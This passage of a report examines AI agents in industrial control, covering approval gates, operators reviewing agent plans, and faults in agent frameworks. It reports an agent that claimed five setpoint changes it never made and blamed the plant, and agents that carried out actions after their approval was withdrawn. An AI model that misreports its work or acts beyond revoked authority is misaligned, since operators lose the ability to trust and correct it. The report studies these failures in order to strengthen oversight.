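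The agent could send commands without a person's approval. Before a run, a person could see which setpoint the agent might change and by how much, but not the next command or the reason for it. Letting the agent act freely within a set range seems reasonable in a test chamber, where the worst result of a mistake would probably be a spoiled experiment.

### Setpoint changes that never happened

Afterwards, an investigator can compare the layer's log with the plant's measurements, which a server records about every 15 seconds. The agents' accounts were much less reliable. In at least four of the 14 runs, an agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. In one temperature run, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back from the plant. It twice saw that the setpoint had not moved and attributed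 the difference to the plant. An operator who relied on its messages might have looked for a fault in the controller.

The live runs used two models. With GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, 24% to 68% of the factual claims in a run had no support in the evidence from that turn. The figure was 4% to 19% for gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data every turn. Joo and Kim conclude that the layer's log should be the record of what happened. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends the same rule for research instruments, where an agent's plan or statement of completion must not replace the record of authorisation or execution.

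Joo and Kim also compared ways of giving an agent knowledge about a plant, using tasks replayed from the plant's records. One version put a long description of the plant in the prompt. Another let the agent query a structured database, which leaves a record of each item it looked up, so a reader can trace a statement to its source. Averaged over four models, agents scored 0.78 with the description and 0.64 with the database, where 1 is roughly full marks. GLM-5.2, the largest model, did about equally well with both, but one of the smaller models often returned no answer with the database and another rarely queried it. For a plant that has to run a small model on site, the database may therefore make the agent easier to inspect but less accurate.

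### A whole procedure on screen first

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes an agent in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California that produces X-rays. The agent writes a complete plan before taking any action. The operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps, and every step that controls the machine needs a person's approval.

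In one example, the agent wrote a program to move a device on the accelerator through 30 positions and back, wait five seconds at each one and measure the size of the beam. One approval of the program would therefore cover about 60 movements. The agent saves an expert a couple of hours of preparation, but checking the code properly takes back some of that time. Operators can also conveniently change the approval settings with a short typed command while the system is running, but the log needs to record who changed them and when.

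### Fixed searches at two gas power plants

GE Vernova's assistant helps engineers find out why a turbine shut down, but it cannot control any equipment. In *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, Fu and Gabriel (2026) explain why they stopped letting a language model plan the search for the cause.

A turbine controller runs a large network of small logic blocks connected by signals. To explain a shutdown, an engineer traces the signal that caused it back through these blocks, which can take hours. The assistant traces the signal using a map of the plant's logic, which at one site contains 221,406 items from seven controllers.

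In an earlier version, an agent chose a search, looked at the result and decided whether to search again. But the assistant offered only eight kinds of search, such as tracing a signal upstream or finding the path between two signals. Fu and Gabriel therefore wrote a fixed plan for each kind:

1. Software matches the question to one of the eight kinds. If the wording is unusual, a language model does this, and it can also decline the question.
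2. Ordinary code finds the signal or block that the user named. If several have the same name, the system asks which one the user means.
3. The code runs the search within fixed limits and reports whether it had to cut the results short.
4. A language model explains the results but cannot alter the evidence on the user's screen.

Fu and Gabriel compared the two versions on 40 questions, running each question three times with the same model and the same map.

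| | Agent plans the search | Fixed plans |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens (pieces of text processed) per question | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Median time | 14.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 seconds | 12.7 seconds |
| Average database calls | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| Overlap in evidence between repeated runs | 0.61 | 1.0 |
| Answer score from an AI judge | 85% | 94% |

The overlap is the number of items two runs share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two runs each returned 20 items, an overlap of 0.61 would mean they shared about 15. An engineer who repeated the agent's search could therefore get different evidence even if nothing in the plant had changed.

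Fixed plans make inspection easier because engineers can review all eight before anyone uses them. With the agent, a reviewer would have to read a new sequence of up to 31 database calls for each question, and the agent sometimes answered without searching. If the same search under a fixed plan returns a different result, someone has updated the map, which carries a version number.

The comparison favours the fixed plans somewhat, because templates for the eight supported searches generated all 40 questions. An agent might do better on a question that nobody anticipated. Evidence that is identical on every run can also be wrong every time, for example if the software misclassifies the question.

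An even earlier prototype used an AI model to read the control logic from a 6,979-page PDF. The results for individual pages looked plausible, but only about half of the connections it extracted from the whole document were correct. These errors would have affected every later search, however faithfully the assistant explained its evidence. Controls engineers then told Fu and Gabriel that the original software could export the logic directly. Loading the export for the same controller took less than 10 seconds.

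Even a correct map shows only what could have caused a shutdown. Fu and Gabriel replayed an October 2025 incident in which a compressor valve failed to follow its command. The search found the logic that compares the valve's commanded and measured positions. Archived readings then showed that the measured position had stayed near 97 while the command fell from 100 to 40. This is the only field incident they report, and they have not measured whether the assistant helps engineers respond faster.

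The same approach could work for agents that control equipment. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends that agents choose from tested routines and supply only limited settings, while ordinary code carries out the steps. A reviewer would then need to check only the agent's choice of routine and settings, since engineers would already have checked the routine itself.

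### Google's cooling controls since 2018

In 2016, Google introduced an AI system that recommended ways to save energy on data-centre cooling. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out themselves. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the operators reported that this took too much effort and supervision. The next version controlled the cooling directly, without operators approving each action.

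Every five minutes, the AI system collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discarded low-confidence actions and any that broke the operators' safety limits. It sent the best remaining action from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checked it again against its own limits. This second check could stop a bad command even if the cloud software had failed.

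Operators could leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules would take over. Gamble and Gao do not describe any preview of the system's next action. A preview might sometimes have been useful, because the system found methods that surprised the operators, such as using winter weather to produce colder water than normal.

Gamble and Gao reported average energy savings of about 30%. Little public evidence has appeared since. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says Google's 2016 claim of up to 40% savings is still the industry's best-known benchmark, and warns that such figures are not always comparable.

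In the main published follow-up, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues tested a similar system at two other sites, a university campus and a building with shops and flats. It used about 9% less energy than conventional controls at the first site and about 13% less at the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

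Two features of these tests would complicate an audit. The building's own control system could modify an action before passing it to the equipment, so a log of the AI's choices would not show what the equipment did. Luo and colleagues also retrained the model every day, and the model occasionally chose actions partly to learn from their results. A facility that approved each model version separately would need a new approval every day, so it would have to approve the retraining method and the operating limits instead.

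### How much industry allows in 2026

Most data-centre operators would not yet allow this kind of control. In *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked 613 operators which decisions they would leave to a well-trained AI system. Only 31% would let it adjust equipment settings within set ranges, down from 35% in 2025, and 16% would let it change equipment configuration, up from 14%, but 71% would trust it to analyse sensor data and alarms. What operators do in practice may differ from these answers, and the survey did not specify the type of AI.

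New products for process plants mostly give advice, which fits the cyber security agencies' recommendation to limit active control. In trials at Chevron and TotalEnergies, Honeywell's control-room assistant warned operators an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026). Chemical Processing reports that Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise are developing agents that could also start corrective actions, though staff would keep control of critical decisions. TechTarget finds that industrial agents mainly coordinate work and make recommendations, and that few are in production.

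A system that needs approval can still have a large effect. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an assistant that writes programs for factory controllers, demonstrated on a machine that sorts coloured discs. An engineer must approve a program before it reaches the controller, but that one approval covers every movement the machine makes until someone changes the program.

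Some companies also want to know how to reverse a change before they allow it. Network owners want an AI system to explain what it proposes to do, why, and what the risks are, according to a report by the Finnish technology site ETN on a survey of industrial data networks by the IT company Advania. Timo Lindfors, who heads Advania's network business, says the system must also present a plan for undoing the change. He expects companies to start with tasks whose effects they can contain, then loosen the limits as the systems prove reliable. He knows of no Finnish site where AI changes an industrial network without human approval.

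Restoring the old settings often fixes a problem on a data network, but physical equipment can take much longer to recover. After each dry-room run, a program outside the agent restored the original setpoint and read it back. The chamber responds so slowly, however, that more than a third of any temperature rise would remain three hours later. The remaining heat is harmless in a test chamber, but in a reactor it could ruin the product. An undo plan for a plant therefore needs to state which command reverses the change, how long recovery will take, and what cannot be recovered.

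## Whether operators do better when automation shows its plans

A plan record can describe exactly how to undo an action without helping the operator who has to approve it. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires some machines to communicate their planned actions, and nuclear regulators worry that operators will second-guess an AI system or stop checking it. Neither the requirement nor the worry shows whether people make better decisions when they can see a plan.

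Researchers have tested this mostly on students in simulated military missions, and occasionally on licensed reactor operators. Seeing more of a plan usually helps people who have to approve or refuse it, up to a point. It did not help reactor operators who watched an agent start up a whole plant.

### Two scales for transparency

About half of the older experiments grade transparency with a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, based it on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. The model has three levels of transparency, one for each of these, shown here with the plan for the two feed pumps.

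| Level | What the agent shows | In the pump plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | Cut the feed to 5.4 t/h, then change to pump B |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Pump A may fail within hours, and a sudden loss of feed would overheat the reactor |
| 3 | The predicted outcome, the chance of success and any uncertainty | The reactor peaks at 65 °C; no instrument measures whether the shared filter is clear |

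A display can include level 3 without level 2. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator with very little time may need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome. Level 1 covers the agent's current and intended actions, while level 3 covers only the future. A display may also include the agent's track record, though a log of past actions is not one of the levels.

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, grades transparency separately for different groups of people. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) lists five groups in the draft standard: users, the public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has five levels, from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

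The levels for investigators concern past actions, because investigators need to trace what led to an accident. Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2 transparency*, an early account of the project, compares the logs they need to an aircraft's flight data recorder. Certifiers need technical details and verified test results, which describe how a system behaves in general rather than what it will do at a particular time.

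Of these three groups, only users could see a planned action in time to stop it. IEEE says they need a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why. Since each group has its own levels, a plant could score very well for investigators while giving its operators no warning.

### Counting right and wrong approvals

A reviewer can mistakenly refuse a sound plan or approve a bad one, so experimenters report two rates. Correct acceptance is the share of sound plans that people approve, and correct rejection is the share of bad plans that they refuse. Overall accuracy combines the two, which is misleading when bad plans are rare.

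Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans and five of them are harmful. The figures are invented.

| | Sound plans approved | Sound plans refused | Harmful plans refused | Harmful plans approved | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 95 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 95% |
| Reads each plan | 85 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 89% |

The second reviewer stops four of the five harmful plans but has the lower accuracy. A manager who tracked only how often reviewers were right, or how rarely they delayed production, would prefer the first reviewer. The ten wrong refusals matter, since leaving a worn pump running can also cause an accident, but they would have to do a lot of harm to outweigh preventing four harmful actions.

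Chen and colleagues also include the case in which the agent is wrong and the operator overrides it with another wrong action. An experiment that offers one good plan and one bad one cannot detect this error, because anyone who refuses the bad plan gets the good one.

Researchers also measure how long people take to decide and how heavy their workload is, the latter usually with a questionnaire on factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration. They measure situation awareness either by asking people questions about the situation during the task or by having them rate their own awareness. These two methods can give different results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) covers one experiment in which transparency improved people's answers to the questions but not their self-ratings, perhaps because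 self-ratings mostly measure confidence.

Many studies also ask people how much they trust the agent. Reported trust is easy to measure but is a poor substitute for the two rates. Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a display that shows an agent is unreliable should lower it. If operators report more trust after a plant installs a new display, they may have learned that the agent is good, or they may just find the display persuasive.

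### Choosing between an agent's two plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) provides the clearest evidence in favour of showing operators more. College students directed unmanned vehicles in simulated military missions. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Every student completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the agent's recommendation was wrong in three of every eight.

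*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the rates for the two higher levels and the gains between levels. The first row follows from these figures.

| What the student saw | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | 76% | 55% |
| The plan and the reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| The plan, the reasoning, and projections with their uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

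A student who accepted every recommendation would have been right in five of the eight missions (62.5%). When the students saw only the plan, they were right about 68% of the time, so their checking added very little. When they saw everything, they were right about 86% of the time, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

Adding the agent's reasoning improved students' acceptance of good plans and rejection of bad ones by about the same amount. Adding statements of uncertainty, such as a note that fog might affect a vehicle's speed, hardly changed acceptance of good plans but raised rejection of bad ones by 14 points. This supports keeping the "Assumptions" row in the pump plan, where the agent states that nothing measures the filter.

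However, the agent made its mistakes because it lacked information that the students had received separately, such as a message about the commander's intentions. The students were like an operator who knows, when the agent does not, that nobody has cleaned the filter since spring. The experiment does not show whether a fuller display helps a reviewer who knows no more than the agent does.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a replication in which people again performed best with the most information, but this time took significantly longer to respond. The extra seconds would hardly matter for a plan that is valid for ten minutes, but they might matter a lot if plans arrived every minute.

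### One detail too many

In another series of experiments, one extra detail cancelled the benefit of giving a reason. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied complacency, the tendency to go along with automation without checking it. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated environment while watching for threats and answering messages, and an agent sometimes recommended changing the route.

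One group of participants saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog ahead. A third group saw the recommendation, the reason, and the age of the report behind the reason, such as one hour. The second group accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations than either of the other two. The third group did not do significantly better than the first.

The two groups that performed worse reported more trust in the agent than the group that performed best. A company that used a trust survey to choose among the three displays would therefore have rejected the one that led to the best performance.

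The age of the report probably did harm because participants could not tell what it meant for the fog, which might have lifted or thickened after an hour. A plan record with readings from 14:05 has the same weakness if the reviewer must work out whether the readings are still good enough. The "Valid until" row is better because someone who understands the process has already made that judgement.

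In a second experiment, participants also had information about both routes from another source. The agent's reasons then brought no clear benefit, even without the ambiguous detail, and seemed to worsen performance among people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. An operator with good instruments may therefore gain less from an agent's reasons than a student who depends on those reasons.

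### Reactor operators in a simulator

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed nuclear operators in a simulated control room. These are the experiments closest to a real plant.

In the first two experiments, operators ran the plant with ordinary automation, such as individual controllers and programs. The more transparent version showed each automatic device's activity next to that device on the process display, and added separate screens for detailed monitoring. The second experiment also had spoken messages about the automation's activity. According to van de Merwe and colleagues' summary of the results, operators using the more transparent version responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations and achieved more of their goals, such as completing a start-up sequence. The operators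 also found the work less demanding, although they had more to look at.

The spoken messages improved the operators' reported awareness of the situation only when they identified both the failed equipment and the cause of the failure.

The third experiment replaced the separate devices with an agent that started up the plant from cold by itself. Operators monitored it and stepped in when something interrupted the sequence. In the less transparent version, they had to infer what the agent was doing from the plant's instruments. In the more transparent version, two extra displays showed the current step, any alerts, and the agent's past and upcoming actions.

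This is close to showing operators the agent's plan, and it did not help. Operators with the extra displays achieved no more of their goals than those without them, and the two groups did not differ in reported workload or in tests of their awareness of the process. Those with the displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle of transparency to agents.

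There are at least two plausible explanations. The displays were separate from the process screens, so operators could not watch the agent and the reactor at the same time. Alternatively, a tidy list of completed steps may have reassured operators that all was well. Designers could fix the first problem by putting each planned action beside the equipment it affects, as in the earlier experiments. The second would be harder to fix, because a successful agent produces a reassuring list most of the time.

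Requiring operators to approve actions might also change the result. The operators in the third experiment could watch without deciding anything, whereas someone who must approve a pump changeover has to look at that pump at least briefly. They may still approve the changeover without checking it properly.

### People reviewing a language model's plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found that people approved wrong plans about as readily as correct ones. The 248 participants, recruited online, worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking a repair and setting an alarm. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. It wrote a plan in numbered steps, then carried them out in a simulation.

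Three of the six plans were sound and three had flaws. Half of the participants could edit the plan. Independently of this, half could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent carried it out, while the rest had to accept the automatic result. Everyone had to say whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

Participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted the sound ones 87% of the time, averaged over the three tasks, and trusted the flawed ones just as often. Their trust therefore didn't indicate whether a plan was good, even though the flawed plans were for the tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, such as moving money.

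Some of this trust was reasonable, because a flawed plan can still work. The plan for paying a credit card bill had mistakes in it, yet the agent completed the task correctly in 78% of the fully automatic runs. The currency plan is a better test because the agent always missed a transaction. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step. More than 80% of the participants who saw this plan but could not edit it trusted it, although the tutorial had covered the rule it broke.

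Letting people edit the currency plan improved it slightly, but only about one participant in nine ended up with a correct result. Editing also damaged plans that had been fine, and in the alarm task it lowered the share of correct outcomes from about 92% to 78%. A plant that lets operators edit an agent's plan should therefore send the edited version back through the validator.

Approving actions one at a time helped with one task, planning a trip to Japan. The approved plan was sound but left an important choice open, and when the agent carried it out, it often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. This is a good argument for putting exact commands in a plan record. Step-by-step review raised the success rate from about one run in twenty to more than one in five, but nearly four in five participants who could have corrected the itinerary still ended up with the wrong result.

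Participants who could edit plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who reviewed each action reported more effort. Participants' general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the four arrangements. Those who tended to trust automation, and those with more experience of automatic assistants, were slightly worse at judging whether the agent's results were correct.

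The study has limits as evidence about factories. Its participants were not experts, the money wasn't theirs, and everyone saw the plan, so it does not show what would have happened without one. A current model would also write far fewer flawed plans than GPT-3.5, which would improve the overall results without making people better at reviewing them. Van de Merwe and colleagues call it a conundrum that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively.

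### Does more detail overload operators?

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, argue that showing operators everything about advanced automation would almost certainly overload them. They point to a control-room experiment from 2009 in which transparency distracted operators from their main tasks. (It appears in Skraaning and Jamieson's article, so it may be the experiment with the start-up agent and not separate evidence.)

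Measurements give only weak support to the argument that transparency increases operators' workload. Of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, two found an increase. One recorded longer looks at the display. In the other, the increase was mainly in ratings of physical effort, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. The remaining studies that reported results found no difference or a decrease.

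Overload doesn't explain the convoy experiment very well either. The harmful addition was only a few characters long, and participants didn't report a higher workload with it. People can apparently make worse decisions without feeling busier, so asking plant operators whether they feel overloaded may give false reassurance.

Whether operators can use information where they are already looking seems to matter more than how much of it a display contains. In the first two experiments, the reactor operators had more information but less work, presumably because the display saved them from working out what each controller was doing. In the start-up experiment, the extra information was on separate screens and described the agent more than the plant.

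The timing of the information also matters. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested an imperfect aid that advises a ship which way to turn to avoid a collision. When the instructions before the task explained which factors the aid considered, people followed its advice more often and performed better. Showing the aid's confidence next to each recommendation brought no benefit. In the second experiment, 56 psychology students took part online for about 45 minutes, and the aid's advice was correct in 24 of 32 cases.

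Operators could learn in training, when they have time, what an agent takes into account and what it cannot measure, which would leave them less to read at 14:05. The result of the first experiment needs careful interpretation, though, because following advice more often will improve anyone's score if the advice is usually better than their own judgement, even if they are no better at spotting bad advice.

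Showing operators too little can also be dangerous. Skraaning and colleagues describe software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing treated it as a background function that would never need a pilot's attention, and left it out of the flight manual. On two flights, a faulty sensor triggered the software, the pilots had no way to tell what it was doing, and the aircraft crashed.

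Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that designers should always reveal everything. Electronic stability control in cars works silently and saves thousands of lives a year. A plant can likewise leave most valve movements unannounced, but operators need to know which controllers can act on a valve and to see when a controller is relying on a doubtful reading.

For the pump plan, these results favour a short first screen that shows the commands, the predicted effect and the unmeasured filter next to live readings from the two pumps. The full reasoning could be one click away. This is an inference from experiments on other tasks, and Skraaning and colleagues consider the evidence for the three-level model too inconsistent to validate it. Researchers have put different information at the same level, and the benefits have appeared in some experiments but not others.

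### What the experiments leave untested

Few of the people in these experiments resemble plant operators. In the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, 12 of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, and only one took place in a nuclear control room. Professionals are harder to recruit, but *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 34 nautical navigators interpreted information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. There seems to be no published experiment yet in which control-room staff approve or refuse plans written by a language model.

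The agents also failed far more often than a plant would tolerate. Mercado's agent was wrong in 37.5% of missions, the ship aid gave the wrong turn 25% of the time, and half of the plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* had flaws. People who see a mistake every few minutes have more reason to stay alert than an operator who has approved 200 sound plans in a row, so the students' 81% rate of correct rejection is probably higher than operators would achieve in a working plant.

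A plant could get a more realistic figure by inserting a harmful plan now and then into long simulator sessions. It would have to test many operators over several months, because one operator who catches four out of five harmful plans may just have been lucky. It could also give half the operators the short screen and half the full record, then compare how many harmful plans each group approves.

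## Whether approving or refusing an action takes effect

An operator's refusal of a harmful plan prevents nothing if the software carries out the plan anyway. An approval can also fail, for example if an agent cuts the feed to a reactor but never starts the standby pump. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested for both kinds of failure in shopping, banking and office software. Most refusals took effect, but some software lost approved actions or carried them out after their conditions were no longer true.

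### Two duties that follow from a decision

Deng and colleagues define two duties. Refusal safety means that no refused action may take effect after the decision, even if the system later reverses it. Bounded authorization completeness means that the system must finish every approved action within a set number of steps, provided the action is still possible and its conditions still hold.

In their notation, a decision $d_v$ has a version number $v$ and contains the approved actions $A_v$, the refused effects $D_v$ and the conditions $C_v$. Suppose an operator approves both parts of the pump plan, the feed cut and the changeover, and the agent has only made the feed cut. The outstanding work is

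$$P(\tau) = A_{\text{latest}(\tau)} \setminus \text{done}(\tau) = \{\text{pump changeover}\}$$

Here $\tau$ is the trace, meaning the record of events so far, and the backslash means "without". The word "latest" matters because the operator may issue a new decision that drops the changeover, which would leave nothing outstanding. Completeness, written $F_H$, covers only the eligible actions, meaning approved actions that are still possible and whose conditions still hold. If $E$ is the set of these actions, then

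$$F_H = 1 \text{ if } E \setminus \text{done}(\tau) = \varnothing \text{ at step } H, \text{ and } F_H = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means nothing is left over, so one missing action makes the result 0. If pump B goes out of service, the changeover is no longer eligible, so leaving it undone is not a breach.

Testing only approvals or only refusals would be misleading. In the shopping tests, a program that did nothing prevented all 100 refused effects but completed none of the 100 approved actions. A program that did everything completed all 100 approved actions but also carried out all 100 refused ones. Deng and colleagues therefore ran each case twice from the same starting state, changing only the decision. The approved run shows that the agent can act, so its inaction in the refused run is more likely to be obedience than inability.

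They looked for the effects in the shop's own data, not in the agent's final message, because an agent can report actions it didn't take. The dry-room agent, for example, reported five setpoint changes without making any. When an approved action's effect was missing from the data, they ran the action on a separate copy to confirm that it had been possible.

### Where decisions got lost

The models themselves did well. GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 each handled 100 shopping cases, such as cancelling an order or changing an address. Together they completed 293 of 300 approvals and carried out none of the 300 refused actions. (For each model, no failures in 100 cases is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.7%.)

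Some of the seven unfinished approvals were reasonable. In one, GPT-6.1-Sol found a price difference and asked the customer to confirm. In another, it cancelled one order and then asked again about a second order that the customer had already approved. Honoring a refusal only requires the agent to leave something alone, whereas finishing an approved action requires it to remember what is left to do. On 30 of the tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol completed 142 of 150 approvals without a list of outstanding work in its prompt and all 150 with one. The gain came from too few tasks to rule out chance.

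The larger losses came from agent frameworks, the software that runs a model, pauses it for approval and carries out its commands. CrewAI failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. When the workflow had parallel branches, it saved the approval but sometimes failed to reschedule the approved step. After a repair to the scheduling, it carried out all 672. The runs repeat the same 42 tasks in different arrangements, so they do not show that CrewAI loses half of all approvals in ordinary use.

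Google's Agent Development Kit had a different fault. When a person approved two order cancellations in one reply, it carried out only one, in all nine trials. It carried out both when the approvals arrived separately. In a control room, an "approve all" button could cause the same fault, and the screen would still show two approvals.

Refusals failed mainly in workflows that people had built themselves. Deng and colleagues took 100 public workflows from n8n, a tool for connecting applications, and could compare approval with refusal in 59. Four of those carried out the action after a refusal. Three never checked the answer before sending a customer reply, queueing a video or publishing a social media post. The other followed its refusal branch, then wrote "Approved" in the status field.

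All four workflows had an approval step, so an inspector who checked only that the step existed would have passed them. Pressing "refuse" once during testing would have exposed the fault.

None of this software controlled a plant, and Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to reveal faults, so their results show how an approval gate can fail but not how often one would fail in a factory. An industrial control system may well handle parallel steps more carefully, but a plant that connects one of these frameworks to its equipment would inherit the framework's faults.

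### A transfer approved before the money ran out

In a banking test on another framework, Agno, a person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve would remain in the account. Before the agent resumed, another authorised payment used up the reserve. Agno kept the approval but did not enforce its condition, and made the transfer in all four such runs with each of the three models.

A revised decision could also arrive too late. In four runs with each model, the person withdrew one transfer and approved another, and Agno made the withdrawn transfer before it processed the new message.

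This example is an analogy with invented figures, as the study involved no valves. An operator approves opening a valve that lets nitrogen into a vessel, provided the pressure is below 3.2 bar. Before the agent resumes, another permitted job raises the pressure to 3.8 bar. If the software has stored only the approval and not the pressure limit, it opens the valve and pushes the vessel towards 4.0 bar, where the safety system acts. Taukoor and colleagues tested a similar reversal in their paired commands, in which opening a tank's inlet valve is safe when the tank is 50% full and unsafe at 96%.

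An expiry time would not prevent this, because the pressure can change two minutes into a ten-minute approval. Something has to check the pressure again before the valve opens, and the agent is a poor choice for this. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave agents 18 office tasks and tested two changes partway through each, either withdrawing an approval or altering a fact it depended on. The agents were instructed to act only while the approval and the fact both still held. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed the unauthorised action in 30 of 36 runs without a notice of the change and in none with one. Gemma 4, a smaller model, completed it in 34 runs without a notice and 10 with one.

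Sometimes the agent has no chance to react when an approval lapses or the facts change. In a test of the LangChain framework, 28 updates to support tickets still went through after this had happened, because the framework carried out each stored command without consulting the model again.

Checking for approval just before an action is not quite enough either. When Santos-Grueiro's software checked the approval and then wrote to the database, it missed approvals that someone withdrew between the two steps. Only combining the check and the write into one uninterruptible step blocked every write whose approval had been withdrawn.

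The analogy with the valve does not hold here, because a database can lock a record during a write, but nobody can lock the pressure in a vessel, and a valve takes time to open. The plant's own controller should therefore store the condition, keep checking it while the valve moves, and close the valve again if the pressure passes 3.2 bar.

### When a change should cancel an approval

Cancelling approvals too readily would wear out the people who give them. If an approval depended on every reading in the plant staying the same, it would lapse almost at once.

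Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, tested the rechecking of approvals in 42 scripted business cases. A system that checked each approval only once missed all 15 that later became invalid. A system that recorded the facts behind each approval and checked them again caught all 15, though in one case the action had already taken effect. The number of proposals sent to a person rose from 5 to 14 out of 43. Because the researchers wrote the cases and chose a comparison system that could not recheck anything, the increase in human work is more informative than the difference in invalid approvals caught.

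They also tried five cases in which only irrelevant facts changed. A version that treated every change as important cancelled all five approvals, while a version with a list of relevant facts cancelled none. For the valve, engineers would have to list the readings that matter and give each a range, such as "below 3.2 bar" instead of "3.04 bar". If they leave out a relevant reading, an approval could again remain in effect after that reading has changed.

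In this design, an approval stays cancelled even if the facts return to their old values. That seems right for a plant, because if the pressure rises to 3.8 bar and falls back to 3.0, the operator should find out why before anyone opens the valve.

Approvals can also be limited to a single use. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes marking an approval as used just before the action starts, so that a crash cannot make the system repeat the action. However, a crash may then leave the action undone until someone approves it again. Leaving the action undone is usually safer than repeating it for a valve that adds gas, but perhaps not for one that supplies cooling water.

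### Actions that run while the gate is closed

An approval gate may also hold one action and let a related one through. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six agent frameworks, five of which can ask for approval before an action. In all five, when an agent issued two actions in the same step and only one needed approval, the other ran while the person was still deciding. With real models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs, which were all the runs where a model issued the actions together. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear.

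Suppose an agent asks to open a pump's outlet valve, which needs approval, and to start the pump, which does not. The pump would start while the operator was still reviewing the request and would run against a closed valve, which can overheat it. Refusing to open the valve would then prolong the danger. The approval gate should hold every action that depends on the one under review.

Stop buttons can fail in similar ways. Khan found that some actions took effect after the framework had reported them as cancelled. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists another case, in which someone presses stop, then clicks "Allow" on a request still on the screen, and the step runs. Khan's remedy is to send every command through a gate outside the framework. This works only if the agent has no other way to reach the equipment.

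### What a log needs to expose each fault

A log entry that reads "Alice approved" does not identify what she approved, as Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out. The faults above suggest five fields that would link a decision to its effect. For the nitrogen valve, they might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan version | Plan 81, version 2, action 1: open valve V-12 to 30% |
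| Decision | Approved by J. Okafor at 14:05 |
| Conditions | Vessel below 3.2 bar (3.0 at approval); expires at 14:15 |
| Command sent | 14:09:10, open V-12 to 30%; vessel at 3.8 bar |
| Observed effect | 14:09:18, V-12 at 30%; vessel at 3.9 bar and rising |

An investigator can see at once that the command went out at 3.8 bar under an approval that ended at 3.2. Other faults leave other patterns:

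| Fault | Pattern in the log |
|---|---|
| The agent forgets an approved action | An approval, but no request from the agent and no command |
| The framework loses an approved action | An approval and a request from the agent, but no command |
| The workflow ignores a refusal | A refusal, then the command |
| A withdrawn plan goes ahead | A command from version 2 after a decision on version 3 |
| An action runs during the pause | A command before the decision on its plan |
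| The equipment does not respond | A command, but no change in the valve's position |

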